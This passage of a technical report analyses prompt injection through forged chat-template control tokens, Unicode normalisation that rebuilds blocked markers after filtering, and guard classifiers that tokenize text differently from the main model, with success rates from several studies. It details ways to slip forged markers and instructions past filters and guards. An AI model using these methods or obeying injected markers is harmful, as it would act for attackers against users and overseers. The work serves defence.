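| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |
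| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |

The Reserved version, left out of the table, stayed within 1.7 points of Matched throughout, so the extra tokens barely weakened the attack. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, removing the reserved IDs eliminated most of the attack's effect in five of the six rows and half of it in the other. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, an attacker whose markers were split did worse than one who used no markers.

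Qwen3-8B behaved differently, with a gap of 8.1 points for direct harm and no significant gap for data stealing, yet the split template still beat plain text by about 50 points. The model had evidently learned what its markers look like as text. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker, which left the token count unchanged, direct-harm success fell by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but changed by less than 5 points on the other three models. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18.0 points for direct harm.

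The gap also depends on what the attacker writes. Two other forged blocks produced gaps of 18.8 points and zero on Qwen3-8B, while the gap on Llama-3.1 stayed between 54 and 62 points. A team that tests its model with a single payload could therefore underestimate the gap.

### Longer tasks and tool markers

InjecAgent checks only the model's next tool call. AgentDojo runs whole tasks and counts an attack only if it achieves the attacker's goal, which happens less often. On 409 pairs of a user task and an injected task, the identity gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. A second set of tasks was also run on Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B. The gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and task area, but it was significant in every run for only six of them.

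These gaps look smaller than the InjecAgent ones partly because fewer attacks succeeded in the Matched cases. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack on Llama-3.1 succeeded in 19.1 percent of Matched cases and 6.7 percent of Split cases. The gap is 12.4 points, but splitting removed about two thirds of the successful attacks, a slightly larger share than on InjecAgent's direct-harm cases. For a deployed agent, that share is probably more useful than the gap.

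Zhan and colleagues also built a forged block entirely from the tool markers that `split_special_tokens` leaves whole. Its identity gap was 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models tested, though it succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than the forged system message. The option therefore blocks the more dangerous attack but leaves one that still gives the attacker a measurable advantage.

### Why a reserved ID has this effect

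Zhan and colleagues tested whether the attack depends on the marker's embedding by keeping every token in place and replacing only the embedding at each marker position. On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded in 98.2 percent of direct-harm cases with the marker's own embedding, 96.1 percent with that of a different control token, and 98.4 percent with that of the most similar ordinary token. With the average of the embeddings of the marker's own pieces, it succeeded in only 58.4 percent.

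So on Llama-3.1 the authority comes from one embedding, or a region of similar ones, rather than from a particular ID. The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker because all its results lay between 76.9 and 86.9 percent, which left little room for differences between substitutes. Within that range, the pattern was the same: another control token's embedding did not weaken the attack, and the two substitutes made from ordinary embeddings did no better than splitting.

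The embedding appears to get its influence from training. Zhan and colleagues compared three models with their base versions, which had not yet been through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests in a chat. Because base models don't end their turns reliably, the researchers compared logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. They measured the lead of the attacker's tool over the user's tool, and how much the reserved marker changed that lead. The marker added 7.82 in the tuned Qwen3-1.7B and 0.15 in its base version. In Qwen3-8B it added 0.68 after tuning but reduced the lead by 0.46 before, and in Seed-OSS-36B it added 0.33 after tuning but reduced the lead by 2.60 before.

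The direction is the same in all three pairs. The sizes are harder to interpret, since Seed-OSS-36B had the smallest logit effect after tuning but one of the largest gaps in attack success. Zhan and colleagues suggest that, because control tokens appear in training only at genuine boundaries between messages, the model can learn to treat their embeddings as a signal that a new instruction is coming. A forged marker with the same embedding would then send the same signal.

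Without that signal, a model has to work out from the text that a new turn has begun. Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. When the researchers switched this off, Split's success on direct harm fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent. Success with the reserved IDs rose slightly, so the gap between the two widened from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Qwen3-32B showed a similar but smaller change. On GLM-4.5 the gap barely changed, because Split already succeeded in only about 12 percent of cases with reasoning on. For teams that turn reasoning off to save time or money, a safe encoder on a model like Qwen3-8B is therefore much more useful than it would be with reasoning on.

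### Experiments in which appearance mattered more

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) concludes that a model relies mainly on how text looks to identify its role. The researchers measured which role a model internally assigns to each passage, using detectors built from ordinary web text placed inside different role tags, so that only the tags distinguished the roles. When a passage's style conflicted with its tags, the style had more influence on the role the model assigned. A tool result written like a user's request could therefore register as one, with or without a forged marker.

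Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, ran almost the same comparison as Zhan and colleagues on Qwen3-8B and found no effect. They used only cases in which their template attack worked and a plain injection failed. When they split the markers into single characters, the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell from 100.00 to 99.99 percent. Replacing the angle brackets with HTML codes lowered it to 46.29 percent, and deleting the brackets lowered it to 0.05 percent. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax rather than specific special tokens.

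Zhan and colleagues explain the missing effect as a ceiling. When they applied the same measurement to their own cases, the probability on Qwen3-8B started above 99 percent in every one. Splitting lowered the average only from 99.998 to 99.860 percent, much as Deng and colleagues had found. But when they let the model write its reply and counted successful attacks, the same split lowered the success rate by 54 points. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, it fell from 95.52 to 55.72 percent.

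Another possible reason is the way Zhan and colleagues measured the probability. They added the opening of a tool call to the prompt and checked which tool name the model would write next, which assumes that the model would have called a tool at all. In the experiment with reasoning switched off, the share of Split replies with no tool call rose from 25 to 64 percent, and this measurement cannot detect such failures.

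The ceiling undermines the claim that special tokens do not matter, but Deng and colleagues' other findings still stand. Deleting the brackets stopped the attack almost completely, and Zhan and colleagues also found that the text accounts for most of the attack's effect on the same model, Qwen3-8B. Generalising from that model to others would be a mistake.

### Why Yang and colleagues found a small effect

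The strongest evidence that a forged turn's appearance matters comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested nameless tokenization on five models. Each model had to classify or answer questions about 296 short texts. The attacker added an instruction to the user's message telling the model to reply with a fixed string, and the attack succeeded if that string appeared in the output. The same instruction was tested with nothing before it, with a forged turn encoded as ordinary tokens, and with the same forged turn encoded with reserved IDs.

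With a system message that only described the task, the average success rate was 62.4 percent without the marker, 92.8 percent with the marker's text but not its reserved ID, and 99.9 percent with the reserved ID. The text added 30.4 points and the ID only 7.1. Deliberately misspelled markers did as well as correctly spelled text, at 93.0 percent.

As in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, there was little room for a larger effect. Success with the split marker was already 92.8 percent, so the ID could add at most 7.2 points, and it added 7.1. Only Ministral-3-8B had much room for improvement, and there the ID raised success from 67.2 to 100 percent. This ceiling does not explain every result, though. When the instruction was worded differently, Ministral-3-8B followed about two thirds of injections with or without a marker, however the tokenizer encoded it, so in that case the wording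 decided the outcome.

The result also changed when Yang and colleagues added a one-sentence defence to the system message, which told the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instruction inside it. The second row of the table shows the average of their per-model results with this defence.

| System message | No marker | Marker as ordinary pieces | Marker as reserved ID |
|---|---|---|---|
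| Task only | 62.4 | 92.8 | 99.9 |
| Task and one defensive sentence | 33.6 | 43.4 | 69.9 |

With the defensive sentence in place, the marker's appearance raised attack success by only about 10 points and its reserved ID raised it by about 27, so the ID now had the larger effect. Results varied widely between models. Gemma-4-31B followed almost no injections with the sentence, while GPT-OSS-20B followed nearly all of them regardless. The ID mattered most on the two models that the sentence otherwise protected well. On Llama-3.1-8B, the sentence cut the plain injection's success rate to 4.1 percent, but the forged turn still succeeded 98.3 percent of the time. Removing the IDs lowered that to 50.0 percent. On Ministral-3-8B, removing them lowered the forged turn's success rate from 99.0 to 23.3 percent.

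Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, which makes them easier to compare. Using its reserved IDs gained the attacker 0.3 points when the attacker's text was in a user message and the model had no warning about it. The gain was 48 points when the system message contained the warning, and 58 points in the direct-harm cases from Zhan and colleagues, where the text arrived in a tool result. A model normally follows instructions in a user message, so an attacker who can write there has little need to forge a boundary. Developers increasingly train agents to give tool results the lowest priority, so an attacker writing in one has more to gain by making the text appear to come from someone else.

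The tool markers in Yang and colleagues' tests fit this pattern. Only two of their models have a tool role in their template. Even with the task-only system message, forged tool results succeeded 33.1 percent of the time on average with reserved IDs and 7.4 percent without them. Nearly all of the drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, because Ministral-3-8B ignored forged tool results in either encoding.

The second row of the table applies to the hospital, because its letters are untrusted text by design. Any sensible system prompt would tell the model to treat a referral letter as material to summarise. The better that instruction works, the more an attacker gains from a marker that can override it.

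### When removing the ID helped the attacker

Yang and colleagues also forged a system message inside the user's text, and this attack became stronger once the reserved IDs were gone. With the task-only prompt, its average success rate rose from 46.9 percent under the standard tokenizer to 68.0 percent under nameless tokenization. Success rose from 25.7 to 90.9 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 8.8 to 51.7 percent on Gemma-4-31B, and from zero to 27.0 percent on Ministral-3-8B. It fell from 100 to 71.3 percent on Qwen3.8-27B and hardly changed on GPT-OSS-20B.

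Yang and colleagues point out that when the encoder splits the forged markers instead of producing control token IDs, the forged text stays inside the live user turn. The attack's structure suggests that this could help it, because the model is about to answer that turn. With real control tokens, the attacker's instruction moves into a system message, followed by a new, empty user message. The model may then respond to the empty message or treat the system text as background.

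The same change has the opposite effect in a tool result, because the split text stays in a message that the model is less likely to obey. This probably explains why the forged system message in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues lost most of its effect on three of four models. If the hospital's model gives tool results a lower priority, the hospital could reduce the problem by passing letters as tool results instead of pasting them into the user's message. Yang and colleagues do not report the forged-system attack under the defensive system message, so it isn't clear whether one sentence would have prevented the increase.

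### Attackers who search for a substitute

The figures so far are for an attacker who copies the published template. An attacker who knows that the encoder splits real markers can try other spellings, which contain no control token and so are encoded like ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues tested such spellings against their own defence. They fixed six simple respelling rules in advance, then searched among 115 to 133 candidate spellings per model. They chose the best candidate on one set of cases and measured it on another. The table gives the attacker's best success rate on direct harm, in percent.

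| Model | No defence | Defence, six fixed rules | Defence, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

The defence removed 11 to 52 points from an attacker limited to the fixed rules, but only 2 to 12 points from one who searched for substitutes. On three of the four models, the best substitute used ordinary tokens whose embeddings resemble those of the control tokens, as expected from the embedding experiment on Llama-3.1. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that removing special tokens from the input protects less well than researchers had expected against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce forbidden content.

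None of these spellings produces a control token, so the encoder's guarantee still holds. A search also takes more work than copying a template, because it requires the model's embeddings and many trial runs, though both are easy to get for an openly released model. If the hospital fine-tunes its own copy and keeps the weights private, an attacker could still search on the public version, but neither group tested whether a substitute found on one version works on another.

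Defences that change the model can block more attacks, but they can also make it less accurate. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of one model that differed only in how training had separated instructions from data. The version that represents instructions and data with different embeddings let through at most 0.3 percent of any attack, with either tokenizer, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7 percent, against 86.1 for the version with no separation. The third version, which marks each segment of the prompt in its embeddings, kept almost all its accuracy. With that version, nameless tokenization cut the success rate of the forged user turn from 26.0 to 2.0 percent but raised that of the forged system message from 20.6 to 63.2 percent, the same reversal as before. A team that combines a training defence with a safe encoder has to test the combination, because one measure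 may weaken the other even if each helps alone.

### What this means for a new domain token

Both groups studied markers that a model's publisher had trained. A token that a customer has just added has an untrained embedding, so at first its ID should carry little or no authority. The comparison of base and tuned models suggests that it gains authority through fine-tuning. If the hospital fine-tunes its model on thousands of prompts in which `@@order` always comes before a genuine instruction, the model has the same opportunity to learn the association as it had with the publisher's markers. Neither group tested this, so the size of the effect for a new token is unknown, but a reviewer should assume that it exists.

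By contrast, an attacker gains little by typing "mg/kg", because it appears in both the hospital's text and the letters, and nothing in training would connect it with instructions. The risk depends on the token's role in the training data. A marker with a harmless-sounding name is still unsafe if the team has trained the model to obey whatever follows it.

Some teams may repurpose an existing control token instead of adding a new one, which could be riskier. On both models in the embedding experiment, using another control token's embedding kept the attack at or near full strength, even though that token had a different function. The model would probably treat a repurposed token as authoritative even before the team had trained it on the new use.

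A system prompt can also give a marker authority without any training, for instance by telling the model that text after `@@order` comes from the hospital. The model then connects the instruction with the marker's spelling, which survives even when a safe encoder splits the marker. The encoder would therefore probably give less protection. Leaving the marker's spelling out of the prompt is safer.

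## Normalisation rules that rebuild blocked text

A filter that searches referral letters for `@@order` would have stopped the hospital's first attacker, but the second got past it because a rule in the tokenizer rewrote the letter after the filter had read it. Any rule that changes text after filtering can cause this, but some rules change far more characters than others.

### The four Unicode normal forms

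The letter "é" can be a single Unicode character, or an "e" followed by a combining accent, a character that attaches to the one before it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls such pairs canonically equivalent, because they should look and behave the same wherever software displays them correctly. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and links characters that represent the same basic character but may differ in appearance or use, such as a wide letter and a plain one, or a superscript 9 and an ordinary 9.

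The standard defines four normal forms. NFD splits characters into their canonical parts and puts combining marks in a fixed order. NFC does the same, then recombines the parts where Unicode has a single character for them. NFKD and NFKC work like NFD and NFC but also replace characters with their compatibility equivalents (the K stands for "compatibility").

*Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a study of how text-analysis software handles Unicode, follows one letter through all four normalisation forms. The letter is a long s (an old form of "s") with a dot above and a dot below.

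| Form | Result | Number of characters |
|---|---|---|
| As typed | long s with dot above · dot below | 2 |
| NFD | long s · dot below · dot above | 3 |
| NFC | long s with dot above · dot below | 2 |
| NFKD | s · dot below · dot above | 3 |
| NFKC | s with both dots | 1 |

NFC leaves the lower dot separate because Unicode has no single character for a long s with a dot below. NFKC replaces the long s with an ordinary "s" and ends with one character, because Unicode does have a character for "s" with both dots. A program can still tell that the writer used a long s after NFC or NFD, but not after NFKC or NFKD.

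The same difference applies to full-width characters, which the hospital's second attacker used. NFC and NFD leave them unchanged, while NFKC and NFKD turn them into ASCII. The Unicode Consortium warns that the two K forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares them to upper- and lower-casing, which help a program identify the core meaning of a text but may not be appropriate changes to the text itself. NFKC reduced the number of different characters in Di Cristofaro's test file from 8,160 to 5,850.

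NFC is much safer, and the W3C recommends it for all content. It could still restore a blocked word written with the Kelvin sign, which looks like a capital K, because it replaces that sign with an ordinary K.

### Lowercasing, accent stripping, replacement and deletion

Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes the other normalisation rules a team can put in a tokenizer. The table lists the main ones and the kind of blocked text each could rebuild.

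| Rule | Effect | What it could rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase | "Hello World" becomes "hello world" | A lower-case marker typed in capitals |
| NFD, then StripAccents | "café" becomes "cafe" | A blocked word typed with accents |
| Replace | Swaps a chosen string or pattern for another | Whatever the replacement produces |
| Deletion, through Replace or a cleaning rule | Removes the chosen characters | A blocked word with a removable character inside it |
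| Precompiled | Applies a character map stored as binary data | Whatever the map produces |

A team can chain these rules, and the library runs them in the order given. StripAccents deletes combining marks, so NFD has to split an "é" stored as one character before StripAccents can remove the accent. NFD also splits the sign ≯ ("not greater than") into an ordinary > and a combining stroke, which StripAccents then deletes. Rules that a team added for French names can therefore produce an angle bracket, which is part of many control tokens.

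Deletion can join text that a filter saw as separate. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* gives the example of a gateway that checks for the word "delete". Someone sends "deXlete", where X is a character that a later process silently removes. The gateway lets the text through, and removing X then produces "delete". The consortium has not maintained the report since 2014 and warns that newer standards conflict with some of its advice, but the current standard still contains the same warning about deletion. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) quotes the standard's statement that silently skipping malformed text is "strongly discouraged", because joining what comes before and after can give the text a new meaning. The usual alternative is to replace the unwanted character with a visible one, U+FFFD, which keeps the two halves apart.

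A reviewer can read most of these rules in tokenizer.json, but not Precompiled. Its map comes from a file made by SentencePiece, another tokenizer library, and can contain the same conversions as NFKC without that name appearing anywhere. The only practical way to check for them is to pass sample characters through the rule and look at the output.

### Full-width brackets and bars, step by step

Many models use control tokens that consist of a name between ASCII angle brackets and vertical bars. NFKC converts the full-width left bracket (U+FF1C), bar (U+FF5C) and right bracket (U+FF1E) to those ASCII characters. Suppose the hospital adopts a marker in this style, registers it with `add_tokens`, adds NFKC to the tokenizer, and puts the marker's ASCII spelling on the filter's list.

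1. A letter arrives containing the marker, with its name in plain letters but its two brackets and two bars in full width.
2. The filter compares the letter with the ASCII spelling. Four characters differ, so it finds no match and passes the letter on.
3. The tokenizer searches the raw text for added tokens and finds nothing, for the same reason.
4. The normaliser applies NFKC, and the text now contains the marker's exact spelling.
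5. The tokenizer searches the normalised text, finds the marker and produces its reserved ID.

The last step depends on the `normalized` flag, which `add_tokens` turns on by default. With the flag off, the subword model splits the rebuilt string into ordinary pieces. If the filter reads the text after normalisation, the letter never reaches the tokenizer.

| Order | What the filter reads | Outcome with `normalized` on | Outcome with `normalized` off |
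|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then normalise | Full-width characters, no match | Forged control token | ASCII marker as ordinary pieces |
| Normalise, then filter | ASCII marker, match | Letter rejected | Letter rejected |

Turning the flag off protects the marker but not the filter's other entries. If someone types a blocked phrase in full-width letters, NFKC will still convert it back to the blocked text, and no added-token flag can prevent this because no added token is involved.

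### An old fault in web software

Security engineers have known about this mistake for decades. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that validates its input before converting it to a standard form, and so misses data that becomes invalid in the conversion. In the entry's example, a program checks whether a file path begins with the name of a safe folder. An attacker adds two dots, which mean "go up one level", after the folder's name, so the path passes the check but resolves to a location outside the folder. The fix is to resolve the path before checking it.

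MITRE's list of real cases includes a product that changed a file's extension after its security check, so that a request for a .ats file gave access to a protected .hts file. MITRE lists deletion as a separate entry beside CWE-180, called "Validate Before Filter", where "filter" means removing characters.

In 2000 Microsoft issued bulletin MS00-078 for a flaw in how its IIS web server handled UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes. Software could once spell a UTF-8 character with more bytes than it needed. A check that looked only for the normal spelling of a dangerous character would pass the longer one, and a later decoder would turn it into that character. The Unicode Consortium responded by forbidding software to interpret the longer spellings, according to an early draft of its security report. The draft also has a to-do list of other possible exploits, with normalisation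 first.

The other incident involved the characters in the hospital's example. *Unicode issues*, a chapter of an online guide for programmers, reports that attackers used full-width and half-width characters in 2007 to get past security checks. It refers to an advisory from April of that year about intrusion detection systems and web application firewalls. These products looked for attacks by comparing network traffic with lists of known attack strings, much as the hospital's filter compares letters with its list.

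The Unicode Consortium also describes a case that helps show which mismatches are dangerous. One program registers user names exactly as typed, and another converts them to a standard form before granting access. Someone can then register a name that differs from a colleague's but converts to the same form, and receive the colleague's access. If only the registry converts names, the worst result is that a legitimate user cannot log in. Similarly, blocked text gets through a filter when only the tokenizer normalises, while normalising only in the filter usually just causes false alarms, with one exception that depends on how the model's own markers are spelled.

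### What the test on published tokenizers found

Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this route directly, in an experiment with 16,415 altered markers. They made the markers by changing the case of control strings, inserting spaces and zero-width characters (which take up no room on the page), substituting full-width characters, and applying the four normal forms. With no defence, 27.3 percent of the markers produced a reserved ID. With `split_special_tokens` on, 5.1 percent still did, and 18.3 percent did on Qwen3.8-27B. Simple filters that search for the exact control strings blocked all the altered markers.

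The altered markers that produced reserved IDs probably still contained the original spelling, because the string filters stopped all of them, and a filter that searches for exact strings can stop only text that contains one. The 27.3 percent is therefore probably not the share of disguised markers that a tokenizer rebuilt. None of the four normal forms changes ASCII text, so "normalising" an ASCII marker returns the same marker, and adding a space beside a marker also leaves it intact. The 5.1 percent that survived the splitting option is also more likely to come from Qwen3.8-27B's template than from normalisation, because Qwen3.8-27B was the only one of the five models whose template uses markers without the special flag.

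There is therefore little evidence for this route on tokenizers as released. Yang and colleagues also included full-width and normalised spellings in their wider audit of 256 tokenizers, but give no separate figure for these. The risk lies in rules that a team adds afterwards, which no published test covers.

The same experiments give some idea of how much a rebuilt marker would help an attacker. Escaping puts full-width look-alikes into a control string, so an escaped attack should succeed about as often as one that uses a full-width marker no rule converts back. The undefended attack gives the success rate if a rule does convert it. The table gives success rates in percent for the forged user turn, with the defensive sentence in the system message.

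| Model | Marker stays full-width | Marker becomes a reserved ID |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 27.4 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 45.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0 | 98.3 |

The averages are 47.3 and 69.9 percent, but almost all the difference comes from Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. For forged tool results on Qwen3.8-27B, the rate was 3.0 percent with full-width markers and 53.4 percent with reserved IDs. Without the defensive sentence, full-width markers already succeeded in 94.7 percent of forged user turns, so rebuilding them could add little. As with other forged markers, the reserved ID matters most when the prompt is otherwise well defended.

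### When normalisation changes the meaning

Normalisation can also corrupt text that nobody has tampered with. Under NFKC, a laboratory result of 7.2 × 10⁹ cells per litre becomes 7.2 × 109, because the superscript 9 turns into an ordinary digit. The dose in "2½ tablets" becomes what looks like 21/2, because ½ expands to 1/2 with no space before it. The model receives only the altered text, so it can detect the error only from context.

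Other rules do similar damage. Lowercasing turns Mg (magnesium) into mg (milligrams). Accent stripping turns the Spanish *años* (years) into *anos* (anuses). Combined with NFD, it also reverses comparisons, turning "≯ 5 mg" (not more than 5 mg) into "> 5 mg" and ≠ into =. These errors are worse than a missing word because the result still looks like a normal clinical statement.

Di Cristofaro notes that specialists call NFKC and NFKD "destructive" and generally recommend NFC or NFD. He still used NFKC so that a search for a word would find every typographic version of it, but he stored the original spelling beside each word that the rule changed. He also replaced emoji with their names before normalising, partly because NFKC would have turned the trademark sign into the letters TM. Keeping both spellings suits a collection of texts that people search, but a language model normally receives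 one version of the text, so the team has to decide which one.

### Templates that contain full-width characters

DeepSeek writes its turn markers with ASCII angle brackets and full-width bars. NFKC converts those bars to ASCII, so a rule meant for letters in incoming text can also alter the model's chat template.

The effect depends on where the rule runs. If the application normalises the whole rendered prompt before tokenization, the markers no longer match their entries in the vocabulary. The model then receives ordinary pieces instead of turn-boundary tokens, much as if a developer had split special tokens throughout the prompt. If the rule runs inside the tokenizer and the markers have `normalized` off, the first search finds them in the raw text and the template works as before.

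With `normalized` on, the result depends on whether the program also normalises the marker's own spelling before comparing it with the text. If it doesn't, it will never find the marker. Otherwise the template will keep working, but the program will also accept the ASCII-bar spelling, which gives attackers a second way to type the same control token. Yang and colleagues audited DeepSeek tokenizers but did not test the effect of adding a normalisation rule to one.

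Full-width markers are also the exception to the principle that a filter can safely normalise more than the tokenizer does. If the filter applies NFKC to its copy of a letter and compares the result with a list of DeepSeek's markers in their original spelling, it misses a genuine marker, because NFKC has changed the marker's full-width bars to ASCII bars. The tokenizer receives the original letter and matches the marker in its first search. Because the tokenizer searches both the raw and the normalised text, the filter has to compare the raw letter with the raw list and the normalised letter with a normalised list.

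Even NFC can damage a template if it runs on the joined prompt. The Unicode Consortium notes that joining two normalised strings may produce one that is not normalised, because a combining mark at the start of the second attaches to the last character of the first. For example, NFC turns an "a" followed by a message that begins with a combining circumflex into "â". Similarly, it can merge a > with the combining stroke that NFD separates from ≯. If a user message began with this stroke and came directly after a marker ending in >, NFC would change the marker's last character. Markers with `normalized` off are safe from this too, because the tokenizer finds them before it normalises the text.

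### Removing the rule or moving it ahead of the filter

If a team added the rule to a model trained without one, the simplest correction is to remove it. The model then receives text in the form it was trained on, the tokenizer no longer rebuilds blocked text, and exponents and fractions survive. The team loses the tidier input it wanted, and unusual characters in scanned letters will take up more tokens. A filter still has to recognise full-width text after the rule is removed, because a model may understand that text anyway, as the success rates for full-width markers show.

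If the publisher trained the model with the normalisation rule, the team should leave the tokenizer unchanged and run the filter on the normalised text. The model's vocabulary reflects normalised text, so removing the rule would give the model input it has rarely seen.

The alternative is to normalise each letter when it arrives, then give the same normalised text to the filter and the tokenizer. MITRE recommends this order and also advises against decoding the same input twice. The filter, the model and the log then all have the same text. The template's full-width bars are also safe, because the application normalises only the letters. There are four ways to get this wrong.

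The most serious problem with moving the rule into the application is that it removes the protection the `normalized` flag provided. Once the application has turned full-width characters into ASCII, the raw text that reaches the tokenizer already contains the marker's exact spelling, and the first search will match it whatever the flag's value. Any marker missing from the filter's list then becomes a forged control token. Moving the rule is safe only if the encoder cannot produce control tokens from message text.

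The filter and the tokenizer can also disagree if they use different code for the same rule. Di Cristofaro found that SketchEngine, a text-analysis service that applies NFKC, left a few characters unconverted, and he concluded that this was deliberate. An outdated copy of the Unicode tables would explain it equally well, since the three characters he lists all entered the standard in version 14, and the service recognised none of that version's 112 emoji either. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that two versions normalise a character the same way only if both define it. Teams can avoid the mismatch by calling the tokenizer's own normaliser through `normalize_str` in the *tokenizers* library. Python's `casefold` is not a substitute, because it only removes differences of case and leaves full-width brackets unchanged, although Hugging Face describes NFKC as the normalisation it uses.

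Normalising text twice can also change the result. Applying any of the four normal forms again has no further effect, but repeating a chain of rules may. If a tokenizer lowercases first and then applies NFKC, lowercasing leaves the trademark sign unchanged and NFKC turns it into "TM". A second run turns that into "tm". If the application runs the chain before its filter and the tokenizer then runs it again, the filter checks "TM" but the model receives "tm". Applying NFKC before lowercasing gives "tm" both times.

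Normalisation can also make text longer. Under NFKC a single character can become as many as 18, according to the Unicode Consortium, although only very rare characters expand that much. A limit on the length of a letter therefore has to be applied after normalisation, like the filter.

The hospital can keep a strict filter without losing exponents by using NFKC only for comparison. The filter checks both the original letter and a normalised copy, then discards the copy. The model receives the original through a tokenizer with no added normalisation rule. This will sometimes block a harmless letter, which staff can release. If scanned letters still need cleaning, a short list of replacements for full-width letters and digits would handle most of it and leave superscripts and fractions unchanged. These replacements would have to run before the filter, because they can also rebuild a blocked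 word.

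## Filters that read text differently from the model

Even if the hospital normalises every letter before filtering it, its guard filter can miss text that the model understands. Many guard filters are separate language models with their own tokenizers, so the guard and the main model can turn the same letter into very different tokens. A change to the main tokenizer can increase the difference.

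### A guard with another vocabulary

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is a small classifier that labels text as malicious if the text explicitly tries to override a model's earlier instructions. It is based on mDeBERTa, Microsoft's multilingual model, so its vocabulary does not come from Llama or from most of the other models it might protect. Meta also modified the tokenizer to resist attackers who insert spaces or break words into fragments.

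*Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) reports that the normaliser in the guard's tokenizer.json applies NFKC and deletes spaces. The tokenizer then uses a method called Unigram to work out where the words begin and end. Each vocabulary entry has a score that reflects how common it is, and the tokenizer chooses the split with the highest total. The table uses invented scores to show how this could work for a letter that contains the words "now here".

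| Possible split of "nowhere" | Total score |
|---|---|
| nowhere | −11.5 |
| no · where | −7.0 − 8.1 = −15.1 |
| now · here | −8.0 − 8.2 = −16.2 |

The guard would receive "nowhere", while a main model that keeps spaces would receive "now" and "here". Chester found that common open models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, use byte-pair encoding instead of Unigram. He showed that someone can word a request so that the guard's tokenizer joins parts of neighbouring words, which removes the terms the guard would have flagged. The guard gave one such request an 82 percent chance of being safe, but a Qwen model still interpreted it as an order to ignore its instructions. Chester tried only a handful of prompts, so his work shows that the gap exists but not how often an attacker could use it.

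TokenBreak, an attack made public in 2025, exploits the same kind of gap in other tokenizer families. It alters a text slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although the model or person receiving it can still understand it. Classifiers that use byte-pair encoding or WordPiece, a related method used in BERT models, were vulnerable, while those that use Unigram were not. A classifier's architecture usually determines its tokenizer, so a reviewer can predict from the model family whether a guard is vulnerable. The proposed defence adds a protective layer to the existing guard. Switching to a Unigram guard would be a weaker remedy, since Chester's target used Unigram.

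Both attacks work on uncustomised systems. Customising adds another problem, because the main model can learn a meaning for a new marker that the guard has not learned. If the hospital fine-tunes its model to obey whatever follows `@@order`, a guard trained on phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" may treat that marker in a letter as harmless clutter. Meta recommends fine-tuning the guard on an application's own prompts, including any special prompt structure, and a team that adds a structural marker has good reason to do this.

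### How much of the text the guard receives

Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, far fewer than most main models. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this difference, in which an overlong prompt gets past the guard and the main model reassembles the malicious instruction from fragments.

Adding domain tokens can make the difference larger. Suppose the hospital rejects letters longer than 500 tokens so that they fit the guard's 512-token window, but counts the tokens with the main tokenizer. A letter full of drug names takes 640 tokens and is rejected. After the team adds those names to the main tokenizer's vocabulary, the same letter takes 480 tokens and passes. The guard's vocabulary hasn't changed, so the guard still needs about 640 tokens for the letter. If the software cuts off whatever doesn't fit, the guard never receives the last 128 or so.

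The hospital should therefore count tokens with the guard's own tokenizer. Meta advises splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. Overlapping the segments would keep a phrase from being lost at a cut, but a guard that scores each segment separately could still pass fragments that are harmful only together.

### When the guard judges the wrong passage

A guard can also receive the full text and judge the wrong part of it. Many guards are language models that take a safety policy and the text to be checked in a single prompt. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found that text imitating the guard's prompt can lead it to judge a harmless passage that the attacker supplied. The harmful request then reaches the main model unchanged.

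Kanwat tested five guards. For each guard, at least one type of forgery made it pass more than 93 percent of the harmful requests that it had flagged without the forgery. These rates exclude requests that the guard missed without any attack, which ranged from 10.7 percent for Qwen3Guard to 72 percent for ShieldGemma. Kanwat measured only the guards' verdicts, so the results do not show how often a main model would have complied.

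The attack resembles a forged chat template, but in several of these guards the labels around the text are ordinary words, so a safe encoder has no control token to remove. Kanwat tried adding reserved tokens to mark the boundaries, but they were a poor substitute for training the guard. Training one guard to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part cut attack success from 75 percent to between 0.8 and 1.6 percent, and adding boundary tokens changed these results by less than one point. The tokens helped only against an attacker who used the guard's scores to search for a forgery. That attacker got 47 of 50 requests past the guard without the tokens and 34 with them.

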